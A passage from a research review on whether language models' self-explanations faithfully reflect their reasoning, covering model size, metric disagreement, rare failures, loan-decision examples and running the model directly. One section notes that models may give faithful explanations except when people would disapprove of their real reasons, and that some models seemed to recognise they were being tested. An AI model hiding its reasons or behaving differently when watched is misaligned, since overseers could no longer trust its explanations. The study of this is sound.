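Small, weak models tend to do badly on several tests, but for capable models the effect of size depends on the test. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models in 2025 and found that faithfulness rose with size within each family, and with accuracy on the task. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models' explanations predicted behaviour better in the Qwen 3 family, but they found no consistent trend among proprietary models. They also report that *Walk the Talk?* found larger models less faithful. Before training, Qwen3-235B scored no better than Qwen3-4B in the cue tests by Hase and Potts, and both had a G-mean of about 35 percent.

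There is also some agreement about subject matter. Mayne and colleagues' prediction scores were lowest on moral dilemmas, and they note that *Walk the Talk?* also found explanations less faithful on ethical issues.

Agreement about single explanations can be much worse. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four models. On a set of commonsense questions, the metrics disagreed on 48 percent of the explanations on average, close to the 50 percent expected from two coin flips.

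Young's 12 models and the 18 reference models in the main study by Mayne and colleagues do not overlap, so researchers cannot yet use prediction rankings to decide which cue test is right, or use cue tests to check the prediction rankings. Applying all the tests to models whose reasons are known would be more informative. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes editing a model so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful, then counting how often a metric gives that explanation the higher score. In the loan example, researchers could train one model to use postcodes and another to use incomes, then check whether prediction scores favour the right explanation for each.

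### Are self-explanations testable at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because a model's answers vary between runs and with small changes in wording. Deleting words may also fail to remove what the model relies on. For example, a model may still report a sentiment after every word that expresses one is deleted.

They leave simulatability out of their discussion because they see it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, but their objections partly apply to it. A noise ceiling can allow for variation between runs, but sensitivity to wording is harder to handle. If a comma changes the decision, few explanations will help the predictor anticipate it. But an explanation that omits the comma is incomplete, so a low score is justified. The objection to deleting words does not apply to tests that use complete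 applications.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the process that produces its answers. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues trained models whose explanations tracked changes in their behaviour, although only on narrow tasks. Another objection is that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. An experimenter can allow for this by using the same instructions for the original and counterfactual inputs, but the results then apply only to a model that is asked to explain itself.

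The paper proposes giving more weight to actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. An applicant who is told their income was too low, and spends a year raising it, will be refused again if the model was using the postcode. Actionability therefore doesn't remove the need to test faithfulness. For this applicant, the relevant test is predicting the model's decision on one counterfactual input, the same application with a higher income.

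### Rare failures

A good average can hide serious failures. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of 33.7 percent across all seven of Mayne and colleagues' datasets, but they made forecasts of its behaviour in moral dilemmas much worse.

Rarer failures are harder to detect. Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, and 5 of every 1,000 predictions are wrong because the explanation hides the model's use of the applicant's nationality. If the explanations disclosed it, NSG would rise only from 33 to 35 percent. Even if 1,000 independent cases contain no such failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

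These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases that matter. Siegel and colleagues warn that ordinary tasks may overestimate faithfulness, because an accurate model has little incentive to hide how it solves them. A model's explanations might be faithful except when people would disapprove of its reasons. Mayne and colleagues also leave open how scores in harmless settings relate to scores in settings where a model has an incentive to mislead. They occasionally saw signs that models recognised they were being tested, which would make the results less predictive of behaviour elsewhere.

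Highly misleading explanations, which lead every predictor to the wrong forecast, usefully supplement the average because they point to particular cases. But they too show up only if the test includes an input on which the explanation fails.

### Why not run the model?

Someone who wants to know what the loan model will do with an application could run the model on it. For a single known input, this works better than reading an explanation. Mayne and colleagues' estimates of how consistently two models answer make it possible to calculate how much better.

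If a model gives its more common answer to an input with probability *p*, two independent runs on that input agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The average of *p*, called the noise ceiling, was 93.6 percent for Qwen3-32B and 97.4 percent for Gemma-3-27B. One extra run would therefore predict the recorded answer at least 88 percent of the time for Qwen3-32B and 95 percent for Gemma-3-27B. These are minimums because differences in *p* between inputs can only raise the rate of agreement. Predictors who read the explanations were right about 81 percent of the time for both models.

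However, not everyone can run the model. A refused applicant usually has only the decision and the reason given for it. A bank's staff may be able to run it but not yet know which applications will arrive. Running an agent that sends payments or deletes files may do the damage that the forecast was supposed to prevent.

Running the model also gives an answer without a reason. Someone has to think of changing the postcode to learn that the model uses it. Explanations can suggest which changes to try, and running the model can then check them. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this combination on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model how an input would have to change for its answer to change, but the suggested changes did not always work. They obtained valid ones by sampling several suggestions and running the model on each to see whether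 its answer changed. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard attribution method.
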